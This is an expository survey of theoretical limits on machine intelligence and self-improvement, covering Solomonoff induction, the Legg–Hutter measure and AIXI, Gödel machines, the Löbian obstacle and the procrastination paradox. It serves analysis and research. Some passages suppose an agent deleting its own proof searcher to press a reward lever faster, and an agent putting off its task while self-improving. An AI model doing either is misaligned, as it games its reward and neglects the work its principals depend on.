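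Theory suggests that better compression should bring better benchmark scores, at least on average. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a model trained on many tasks. A mixture that weights each task by how often it occurs in training has the lowest possible log loss. Li and Teng prove that if a model's loss exceeds that minimum by η bits, its extra squared error, averaged over tasks in their training proportions and summed over all predictions, is at most 0.69η. Benchmarks usually report averages over many tasks, so a model close to the minimum loss should do well on benchmarks that resemble its training.

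A model whose training loss has levelled off close to its minimum can still perform very poorly in a rare domain. Suppose a certain opening has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring under the mixture. If the model replaced its next million predictions after that opening with coin flips, its average loss would rise by at most a thousandth of a bit. But on a task that always begins with that opening and has no randomness, the squared errors would add up to 500,000. For tasks of complexity K, this total can reach the order of η × 2^K, though Li and Teng show that it always stays finite.

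Zenil and colleagues tried to separate compression from generalisation in a small experiment. They gave several predictors the first 16 bits of 48 sequences, each generated by a simple rule, and tested them on the next 64 bits. A statistical method called context-tree weighting had a far lower log loss than a small neural network (0.81 against 6.89), but both continued the sequences with about 54% accuracy. Averaging over all the candidate rules that fitted the 16 bits reached 75%, while favouring rules with shorter programs reached only 65%. This is weak evidence about good compressors, because neither context-tree weighting nor the network compressed well. Assigning even odds to every bit would give a log loss of 1, so context-tree weighting barely beat guessing and the network did much worse.

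### Do language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor?

Several researchers have argued that they do. Wan and Mei, in work from 2025 that Zenil and colleagues discuss, combine a trained language model with arithmetic coding to form a family of programs that print a given text. These programs are part of Solomonoff's sum, so their total weight is a lower bound on M. When training reduces the model's loss, the programs get shorter and the bound rises. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but reply that a rising lower bound need not approach M, since the other programs in the sum may still add substantial weight. They note that a later version of Wan and Mei's work assumes that the bound and M are already close.

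Much of the disagreement is about the training data. Reducing log loss makes a model imitate whatever mixture of sources produced its data. Li and Teng explain that the result is Solomonoff's predictor if the data come from all computable sources, weighted by simplicity. For this reason, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Training on ordinary text does not guarantee this result, but a network might still learn a similar procedure, which Zenil and colleagues do not rule out.

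In their main test, the researchers looked for such a procedure in 26 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. Since nobody can compute the full mixture, they replaced it with a list of 177,591 programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat one digit or a pattern of up to five digits, and the rest derive each digit from the previous one or two. As in Solomonoff's mixture, every extra bit of description halves a program's weight. "Print 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits and a rule based on two previous digits takes 20.43, so the first gets about 117,000 times the weight of the second. The researchers then read each language model's probabilities for the next digit.

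They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far and has no preference for simple programs. By the dominance inequality, a mixture that gives this code a tenth of its weight needs at most log₂ 10 (about 3.32) more bits than the code on any sequence. The researchers' own reference mixture needed at most 3.316 more. All 26 checkpoints exceeded the limit within 24 digits. On its worst sequence, the best checkpoint needed 4.5 more bits than the KT code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

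The limit of 3.32 bits is less informative than it looks, because it follows from the choice of one tenth as the weight. Solomonoff's own mixture would give the KT code a weight that depends on the length of its shortest program, which is presumably much more than 3.32 bits, so even the exact predictor might miss this target. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy dominance with a larger constant. Whether the gap stops growing is a better test. When they extended the sequences to 256 digits, the three checkpoints nearest the limit settled at gaps of between about 7 and 13 bits, as a mixture would. For three others the gap kept growing, which counts against those checkpoints, although 256 digits is too short to show that it would never stop.

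The researchers also tested whether any weighting of the 177,591 programs could produce the models' predictions. They rejected this in 80 of 91 sets of readings, and the other 11 were too noisy to decide. But Solomonoff's full mixture would also fail this test, because it includes programs not on the list.

The results also depend on how the researchers read the models' predictions. They kept only the probabilities for the three digits and rescaled them, discarding up to 83% of the total for one checkpoint. The three checkpoints that settled were also the ones that put the most probability on other symbols. The findings apply to models used as digit predictors in this format, and none had more than 35 billion parameters. Zenil and colleagues regard frontier systems such as Fable and Astra as hybrids that no longer rely on statistical prediction alone.

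If successive models were converging on Solomonoff's predictor, larger ones should distribute their losses across simple and complex programs more like the reference mixture does. The researchers measured this on a scale where 0 matches the mixture and 1 matches the KT code. In one model family, the score fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, but in another it rose from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. When they put a space after each digit, the first family's improvement between 0.8 and 9 billion parameters disappeared. They concluded that the data do not establish an effect of scale in either direction.

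## Whether there is a most intelligent machine

Solomonoff's predictor only receives a sequence, whereas an agent also acts, and its actions affect what it observes next. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's weighting of programs to agents and obtained a numerical measure of intelligence. By their measure, there is a most intelligent agent, but no computer can run it.

### A score that cannot exceed 1

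Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a numerical reward, so the goal is part of the environment. Chess, for example, is an environment that pays a reward for winning. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, and define

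Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ),

summed over those environments. As in Solomonoff's mixture, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights add up to at most 1 for the same reason that an unambiguous code can have only a few short codewords. (The weather codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.) Since no reward total exceeds 1 either, no agent can score more than 1. An agent whose score never falls therefore converges on this scale.

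The formula gives higher scores to agents that do well at many tasks. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a simple agent that records which action has worked best after each observation. Agents that plan ahead score higher still. In one of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it can slide down in the next round for a reward sixteen times as large, but an agent that considers only its next reward has no reason to climb.

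The weights also make some large achievements count for almost nothing. An environment whose shortest program takes 100 bits can add at most 2^−100 to the score, which is less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. A machine that learned to run a hospital might raise its score less than one that learned to win a trivial game.

### The same agents on a scale without a ceiling

If an agent's score is G below the maximum, we can give it a new score of −log₂ G. As the gap halves from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the new score rises from 1 to 2 to 3 and grows without limit, although the original score levels off. Both scales rank agents in the same order.

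The new score does not grow without limit for every agent that keeps improving. If the gap shrinks towards 0.1 but never gets below it, the new score levels off at about 3.32. The logarithmic scale distinguishes an agent that approaches the top from one that gets stuck below it, while on the original scale both curves flatten.

Computable agents can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the measure that gives later rewards less weight. Their agent uses a table to look up what the best agent would do in each of the first k steps, then acts arbitrarily. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the agent's score is within 2^−k of the maximum, which is at least k on the logarithmic scale. But if the environment can send either of two signals at each step, the table needs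 2^k − 1 entries, so each extra point roughly doubles its size. No single program can fill in the table for every k, because the best agent is not computable.

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, objects that a numerical scale can answer questions about intelligence before anyone has studied an agent. If intelligence is a number, and each agent in an endless series is significantly more intelligent than the last, where "significantly" means by at least one point, then the series must eventually surpass any given rival. Alexander sees no reason why this should be true of agents. A master agent could design better and better agents forever while keeping all of them less intelligent than itself.

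Alexander therefore uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1. In his notation, a program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints that one stands for 1, and a program that prints programs for all the finite ordinals stands for ω. Alexander's agents only prove theorems, and their level depends on how large an ordinal they can recognise from a program.

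No machine ranks highest on this scale. For any agent, some program prints every notation the agent will ever recognise. That program stands for a larger ordinal than any of those notations, so a second agent that recognises them all, plus this program and the program that prints it, will rank higher. The scale measures a narrow ability, but it shows that a ceiling of 1 comes from Legg and Hutter's choice of scale and not from the idea of intelligence.

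### AIXI and the choice of reference machine

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest on Legg and Hutter's scale. It starts with every computable environment as a possibility, weighted by 2^−K, and adjusts the weights after each observation. At each step it considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that AIXI's top score is unsurprising because Legg and Hutter's measure is the same weighted average that AIXI maximises.

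No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and the calculation would take far too long even if one could. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as computable only in the limit, so a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random and averaging an agent's performance in them.

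Even the most intelligent agent fails in some situations. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it otherwise. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say yes, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a measure of intelligence that rewards the best choice given what the agent knows, so the measure depends on what the agent assumes before it has much evidence.

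Those assumptions come from the reference machine, the universal computer on which K measures the length of programs. The choice of machine matters little for prediction in the long run, since changing it adds at most a fixed amount to the bound on errors. Leike and Hutter show that an agent has no such guarantee, because it may never take the actions that would correct its assumptions.

The construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and a reference machine that gives about 99% of the weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once it deviates. Deviating therefore has an expected value of at most 0.0099, so AIXI will follow the policy whenever its expected value is above 0.01. While AIXI follows the policy, it never tests whether deviating would end its rewards, so it never gets evidence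 that it wouldn't. If the policy guesses every third symbol of a binary sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI will do the same, and will do worse than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin.

One can also keep AIXI the same and change the reference machine used for scoring. Suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left. Leike and Hutter give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which turning left first leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. AIXI now scores less than 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores more than 0.999. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as we like. Each reference machine has a most intelligent agent, but which agent that is depends on the machine.

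Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short program to translate between the chosen machine and an ordinary one would not rule out the machine that threatens AIXI, which can run the ordinary machine with only 7 extra bits. The requirement also assumes that we already know which machine is ordinary.

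*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but it objects to an earlier step, the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. Without some such weighting, the measure cannot combine infinitely many environments into one score.

### Rounding a ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that intelligence has an optimum for a different reason. In a 2026 post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an optimality bound. Increasing it is less like "making the tower taller" than "making the ball rounder", and once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. This fits his 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge,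 its experience and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. A program that plays excellent chess after millions of games is skilled, but it may have converted experience into skill very inefficiently.

Such a ratio can have an optimum. Any strategy for finding a whole number between 1 and 1,000 with yes-or-no questions needs at least ten questions in the worst case, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Halving the range each time never takes more than ten, so a player whose worst case is eleven can improve it by only one question.

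*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a similar bound for a learner that rewrites its own method of choosing questions. The learner must identify a hidden rule that counts how many of certain yes-or-no features an input has and reports whether the total is odd. It knows the possible features but not which ones count. If r of the possible features are independent, there are 2^r possible rules, and each answer can at best halve the number remaining. The learner therefore needs r questions in the worst case, however it revises itself.

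In Lu's experiments with twelve features, every method needed twelve questions, but the methods differed in how many inputs they could answer with certainty along the way. After Lu changed which inputs came up most often, a program that revised its questioning averaged 50% coverage before the last question, against 9% for a program that stayed fixed. Self-revision helped the program adapt, but a simple rule that always picked the best question for the current sample reached 53% with far less computation.

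Legg and Hutter exclude computing resources from their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their score does favor learning from little data, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is still learning. This part of their score is close to Chollet's ratio. According to Towell, Chollet treats speed, memory and recall as advantages separate from intelligence, most of which people can also get from external tools.

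Towell accepts that people are close to the optimum in learning from few examples but denies that this makes human intelligence near-optimal in general. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which he takes to mean that an algorithm that does well on one class of problems must do badly on another. People can consider only about seven items at once, and Towell thinks the resulting habit of simplifying suits the problems our ancestors faced. He argues that tools do not remove this limit, since a notebook can store 500 variables but does not let anyone think about them all at once. His example of a problem that requires considering many variables together is predicting how a protein folds, which the AI system AlphaFold does far better than people. He concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, and that improving in some may mean getting worse in others.

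The "no free lunch" theorem is weaker support than Towell suggests. It treats all possible problems as equally likely, and most of those have no pattern to learn, so a learner could still be close to optimal for the patterns in our world. But Leike and Hutter's results support his broader point that an optimum depends on how much weight each problem gets. AlphaFold does not refute Chollet, because it learned from more than 100,000 structures laboratories had already determined. It shows that a machine can be more capable than people without learning more from each example.

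Nobody has measured how close people are to the optimum. As supporting evidence, Towell mentions that people score about 85% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, Chollet's set of puzzles, and that AI systems score much lower. That comparison is out of date, since OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 87.5% on the first version of the test in December 2024. Neither score is a conversion ratio, because it leaves out how much experience the person or model had beforehand. If Chollet is right, the limit applies to what a system learns from each example, so a system at the limit could still gain capability from more examples, memory or time.

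### Why no computable predictor is the best

Hutter's proof constructs, for any computable predictor, a sequence that always contradicts its predictions. Legg used the same kind of sequence in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) to show how long a powerful predictor must be. A predictor learns a sequence if it gets every symbol right from some point on. A program for the contrary sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. If those instructions take 50 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor fails on a sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. A predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

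A predictor of roughly that length exists. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. Writing h down takes about n bits. A predictor that contains h can run all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed beyond the current position. Early on, these may include programs that later stop, but far enough into the sequence only those that print forever remain. The predictor then copies the next symbol from the first of them that matches the data so far. Programs that print a different sequence eventually disagree with the data, so after some point the predictor is always right.

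There is no best computable predictor, because a longer one can always learn a wider range of sequences. This also limits a deterministic system that improves itself without outside input. To reproduce such a system after t rounds of self-improvement, we need only its original program, the number t and a few instructions for running it. Even for a billion rounds, writing t takes about 40 bits at most. The system's complexity therefore barely rises, and by Legg's theorem it can never learn all sequences of a complexity much greater than its original program's. It can still become faster and learn many individual sequences that are more complex, and data from outside can increase the system's complexity.

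Legg also proved that no formal system can verify the power of the most powerful predictors. Suppose a formal system could prove, for a very large n, that some predictor learns everything up to complexity n. A short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof, then print that predictor. The program needs to contain little more than the number n, so if n is a million, it might be a few thousand bits long. But the predictor must have a complexity of about a million bits, which contradicts its being printed by such a short program.

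### Whether there is a fastest program

A system that has stopped learning new things may still get faster at what it already does. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor, on any problem whose answers are easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of l bits a share of about 2^−l of the time. If that program finds and checks an answer in t steps, the search takes at most about 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l is constant because it does not grow with the size of the problem.

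The constant can be enormous. If a program runs in one second, the search may take twelve days when the program is 20 bits long and 35,000 years when it is 40 bits long.

Hutter published an algorithm in 2002 that uses proofs to reduce the multiplying factor to 5. Given a precise definition of a function, it spends 10% of its time looking for proofs that some program computes the function within some time limit. It spends another 10% working out those limits for the current input, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. Restarting programs with doubled time allowances multiplies the running time by at most 4, and using only 80% of the time to run them multiplies it by 1.25, for a total factor of at most 5. Finding the proof and computing the time limit add further time. The proof search takes the same time for any size of input, but that time grows exponentially with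 the proof's length, so nobody uses the algorithm in practice.

Blum's speed-up theorem, which the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967, seems to contradict this. It states that, however large a speed-up we choose, some functions have no fastest program because every program for them can be sped up by that much. For example, there is a function f such that for any program that computes f in T steps, another takes at most log₂ T steps on all but finitely many inputs. If a program takes 2^1000 steps on a large enough input, another takes at most 1,000, and a third may take about ten. Running times cannot keep falling forever on any single input, so each faster program is faster only from some later input onwards.

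Blum defined f to rule out fast programs. For each input, he searches a list of all programs for one that answers too quickly and gives f a different answer, so that program does not compute f. The direct way to compute f is to repeat this search, and simulating the programs early in the list takes the most time. A faster method stores a record of which of the first thousand programs have been ruled out, and on which inputs, and simulates only the rest. Storing the record for the first million is faster still.

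Each of these records is finite, but no general method can tell when one is complete, because a later input might rule out a program that earlier inputs did not. Blum later proved that, for large enough speed-ups, no program can take an arbitrary program for such a function and return a faster one.

The two theorems are consistent because Hutter's guarantee covers only programs that have a proof of correctness and a proven time limit that is quick to compute. Hutter's algorithm can be used to compute f, so by Blum's theorem some other program for f is exponentially faster. That program must lack a proof of correctness or a proven time limit that is quick to compute. A self-improving system might find it by luck and be unable to verify it.

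Many everyday tasks do not have an endless series of faster programs. A program that adds two numbers has to read their digits, so no method can be more than a constant factor faster than the one taught in school.

### What rewriting cannot add

There are some problems that no program can solve, however long it runs. The best known is the halting problem, which involves determining whether a given program will ever stop. Lu proves that a machine cannot solve this problem, no matter how many times it rewrites itself.

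Let A be a source of answers that a system can consult, such as a database. The class C(A) contains every yes-or-no task that some program with access to A gets right on all inputs. Lu includes everything changeable in the system's state: its solver, memory, evaluator and improver. If each revision is a computation that uses only A, and the whole process always stops with the right answer, then the task was already in C(A) before the first revision. The proof is that one fixed program with access to A can simulate the entire process, including every change to the improver, and give the same answer.

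The theorem assumes a deterministic system that must be exactly right on every input, with no limit on time or memory. The process must also choose its solver by computation. This requirement matters because, for any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right, and the hard part is choosing between them.

Chen and colleagues, citing the work under an earlier title, read too much into it when they take it to rule out the qualitative jump in capability that accounts of recursive self-improvement assume. Good's argument requires machines that design better machines, and people already design better machines without solving the halting problem. Lu states that the result does not limit practical improvement, and gives the example of an agent that stores the answers to more and more questions, so that it answers an ever-wider range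 of them quickly but never leaves its class. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026), which combines Lu's theorem with two other limits, likewise says that the three together do not mean that capability cannot grow.

The theorem also gives improvement by people no advantage over self-improvement. A finite set of training data cannot move a system out of its class, whoever supplies it, because a program could contain the data. To leave the class, a system needs continuing access to answers that no program using A could compute. An agent that only passed questions to a source of such answers would leave the class without changing its own code.

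Within a class, a machine can still benefit from being able to rewrite more of itself. Tom Schaul argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) that an agent's fixed parts limit its eventual performance, and that making them changeable can only raise the limit, because the agent could always restore their old settings. He adds that a higher limit does not guarantee better performance, because the way the agent learns could keep it from reaching that limit.

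Lu's theorem also depends on the process ending. A process can start by answering "no" to whether a program will stop, run the program, and switch to "yes" if the program stops. Its answer changes at most once and converges to the correct one for every program. Processes that only have to converge can therefore answer questions that no process can answer if it must also signal when it has finished. But as with the search for the shortest program, nobody can tell in general whether the current answer is final. Lu shows that a computable rule for always stopping at the right answer would put the task back in C(A), so no such rule exists for the halting problem.

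## Self-modification that must first be proved safe or useful

A program that rewrites itself can make itself worse, and if it damages the part that does the rewriting, it may never recover. One safeguard is to let it make a change only after proving that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a program in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

### How a Gödel machine decides to change

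A Gödel machine runs once, over a series of time steps, and is designed to maximize its expected total reward before the run ends. Its initial software has two parts that run in parallel. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program, while the other searches for proofs. The machine may eventually rewrite both.

The search starts from axioms that the designer writes in a formal language. Some describe the hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory. Others specify which inputs count as reward and what the designer knows about the environment, which may be very little. The rest specify the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own code. The code therefore has to contain a description of itself, which it can do by including instructions that reconstruct its own text, as in a quine, a program that prints its own text.

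The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs less time, as in Levin's search. These programs can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine has just observed in its own memory. They can also propose a piece of code that would rewrite the machine. The machine runs this code once it has proved a "target theorem" of the form

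u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t),

where u is the reward the machine can expect from then on. The theorem names a time slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time.

Suppose a machine with a million steps left earns 1 point per step. It finds a rewrite that would raise this to 1.1 points but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 1.1 million points. The right-hand side of the target theorem includes everything the machine would do if it kept searching. If the searcher would find a way to earn 2 points per step after another 100,000 steps, waiting is worth 1.9 million points, so the target theorem is false and the machine should keep its searcher. If the first rewrite left the searcher in place, the machine could have both gains, so switching would be better.

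Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this example. If the axioms are consistent, whenever the machine switches, switching is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Strictly, the axioms must also be true, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. A proof of the target theorem also covers how a rewrite affects all later rewrites, so the machine does not need a separate improver for its improver.

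### Where the machine stops

"Globally optimal" here means better than continuing the present search, not better than every possible program. A design that would earn ten times as much does not affect the comparison if the searcher would never find it or never prove it useful.

The machine's design therefore converges when it can prove no further target theorem in the time it has left. This fixed point may be far from a maximum. Some improvements cannot be proved from the machine's axioms, as with some of the faster programs in Blum's theorem, and others have proofs that are too long to find. The machine cannot tell in general whether it has reached the fixed point, so it may spend its remaining time searching for a proof that does not exist. It may also end the search itself. If the most rewarding behaviour is to press a lever as fast as possible forever, the machine may prove that it should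 delete its searcher to save time, which maximises its reward but makes it less capable.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that some useful rewrites have no proof, but says that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements they cannot prove, after trying them out. Some of Schmidhuber's own earlier learning programs did the same, and undid any change that was not followed by faster reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general method can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement, and note that practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have replaced proof with testing.

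### Why a prover cannot vouch for its own proofs

If a rewritten machine can rewrite itself again, its value depends on what it will later prove and do, which its predecessor cannot work out in detail. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this point in a technical report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). An agent that could predict everything a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle. An agent must therefore trust its successor for general reasons, and an obvious one is that the successor acts only on valid proofs.

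A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way. Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove.

The proof relies on three properties of □. If T proves a statement, it can also prove that it does. T can prove that its theorems obey the usual rule of inference: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). And T can prove □φ → □□φ. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ":

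ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves both □ψ → φ and □ψ, so it proves φ. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. Now assume T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. T therefore proves □ψ, and so it proves φ.

Suppose an agent presses a button only if T proves that pressing it is safe, and it is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent would like to reason that the successor will press only buttons that T proves safe, so every button it presses will be safe. This inference requires T to prove □φ → φ, where φ says that a particular button is safe. But if T proved this for every button, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every button is safe, including one that sets off a bomb.

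The agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself on these grounds, so the difficulty does not come from the successor's greater intelligence. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent rewriting its own code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. They were looking for agents that "tile", meaning that each approves a successor built on the same plan, which approves another, like identical tiles covering a floor.

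The obstacle also affects Gödel machines. A machine can prove that it should press the lever without trusting its later proofs, because no alternative could earn more. But Schmidhuber suggests that it may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is useful. A faster searcher makes later rewrites happen sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are good. The machine would have to trust its own future proofs to conclude that the rewrites will be good because it will have proved that they are. It needs another argument, and there may not be one.

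### Trust that runs down

A simple repair is to give each agent a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₁ be T together with the statement □φ → φ for every φ. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T, because T₁ contains the assumption that T is sound. T₂ adds the soundness of T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can therefore begin a sequence of a hundred successors. The last one reasons in T and cannot approve a successor on the same grounds.

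Starting with a stronger theory does not remove the problem. An agent that accepts all these theories at once can approve a successor that uses any one of them, but it has to choose one, and each later generation must then use a weaker theory until none remain. Researchers have also tried keeping the same theory for every generation. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes agents that all share one formal system and search for proofs in a known order, but it first analyzes a case in which they fail to trust themselves. To succeed, they would have to use Löb's theorem to their advantage.

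A weaker theory does not necessarily make a successor worse at ordinary work. If T is standard set theory, it already covers nearly all the mathematics that engineers use, and the statements added in T₁ to T₁₀₀ would rarely help anyone design a faster chip. But each successor can vouch for less reasoning than its predecessor could.

### Alexander's descending ranks

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, proves a similar result using his ordinal scale of intelligence, on which a program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. The simplest examples are:

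| Ordinal | Program |
|---|---|
| 0 | End |
| 1 | Print('End') |
| 2 | Print('Print('End')') |
| ω | Start with X as the text End. Forever, print X and then wrap X in another Print('...') |

The last program prints the other three and then a program for every further finite number. Writing programs for much larger ordinals requires noticing a pattern in the earlier programs and finding a way to generate the whole pattern at once, which is why Alexander thinks the scale captures something of intelligence.

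A program is a notation if it stands for an ordinal in this way. Any program that prints only notations is therefore also a notation. An agent is truthful if everything it knows is true, and its rank is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it knows to be notations. Alexander's theorem is that a truthful agent X ranks higher than a truthful agent Y that it creates, if X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful.

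To prove this, suppose someone told Y to spend eternity listing programs that it knows to be notations. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that prints exactly this list. X need not run P. Since X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list is a notation, and therefore that P is one too. P's ordinal is Y's rank, the smallest ordinal greater than all those on Y's list. Since X knows that P is a notation, X's rank is higher than Y's.

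Ordinals cannot decrease forever. From ω, for example, the next step down must be to a finite number, perhaps a billion, and then at most a billion steps remain. A chain of agents must therefore end if each agent creates the next and knows its creation's code and truthfulness. The title of Alexander's paper refers to a principle, proposed by Darwin, that no line of organisms can fertilise itself forever without an occasional cross with another individual.

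Alexander had earlier presented the result as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Part of the result holds even without his measure of intelligence, namely that there is no endless chain of such agents in which each knows the next one's code and truthfulness. The argument also does not depend on Gödel's self-referential sentences, so it separately supports the idea that trust declines with each successor.

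### What the ranks leave out

The theorem assumes that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. If such an agent knows the rules of chess, it also knows the best move in every position, because the rules determine it. Real reasoners spend most of their effort working out consequences, and a successor that does this better is more capable in an obvious sense. Alexander's scale does not measure such gains, or gains in speed. He accepts that a child could be so much faster than its parent that the parent could never simulate it, and that the child could outperform the parent in any task with a time limit, yet the child would still rank lower on his scale.

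Knowing that the child is truthful is an even more restrictive condition. A truthful agent can print an exact copy of itself, which has the same rank, but this does not contradict the rank theorem because the agent cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would know that it was truthful itself, and versions of Gödel's theorem imply that no suitably idealised machine can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. The rank theorem therefore applies only to creators that know their creations are truthful. A company that tests a new model and finds it reliable 99.9% of the time does not know this in the required sense, so the theorem cannot be used to predict whether the next model will be better.

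Creating an agent at random doesn't avoid the result. If X knows that Y is truthful but knows only that Y is one of several candidates, then X must know that every candidate is truthful, and all of them rank below X.

Two agents can avoid this limit by creating a child together, with each writing part of its code and keeping that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child although neither knows its full code, and the child may then outrank them. But if a single ancestor created both agents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child must still rank below that ancestor. Alexander's agents receive no observations, whereas a child that learns from data its parent never saw may come to know things the parent could not derive from the child's original code.

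The theorem is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion in any practical sense, because the chain can be long even where all the assumptions hold. Chalmers's argument requires perhaps a hundred steps of improvement, and the theorem allows a chain of a hundred agents, each a thousand times faster than its parent.

### The button that nobody presses

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, now numbered so that each proves the next one sound. Such a series might avoid the countdown, but if its theories all include ordinary arithmetic, they have only "nonstandard models". These models satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but contain extra numbers that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. A theory with only nonstandard models is consistent, but it proves at least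 one false statement about the ordinary numbers.

The paradox shows how a false claim like this can lead to failure. It involves an endless series of time steps, with a new agent in charge at each one. Every agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it immediately.

If the second agent presses the button, the first doesn't need to. If the second agent doesn't press it, it must have proved that a later agent will, and the first agent trusts its proofs. The first agent concludes that someone will press the button later, so it leaves the button alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. Each agent has proved that the button is pressed at some step n, but n can't be any ordinary number. In the nonstandard models, the button is pressed at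 one of the extra steps that come after all the ordinary ones.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the flaw to the endless sequence of systems that each consider the next one sound. It also restates the problem for agents that consult an oracle about one another's behaviour instead of proving theorems, so the problem isn't specific to formal proof. An agent could make the same mistake if it keeps improving itself before starting its task, trusting that a better version will start it.

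A deadline solves the problem, since the agent at the last step can't rely on anyone else and has to press the button. A penalty for delay also works. If the reward halves with every step, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2, so the first agent presses at once. The countdown of theories helps for the same reason as a deadline. If each agent can trust only a successor with a weaker theory, some agent eventually has no successor to trust and has to press the button itself.

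### Keeping the checker fixed

Researchers found ways around both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes the solutions as "by no means satisfactory". One alternative is to let a system rewrite most, but not all, of itself.

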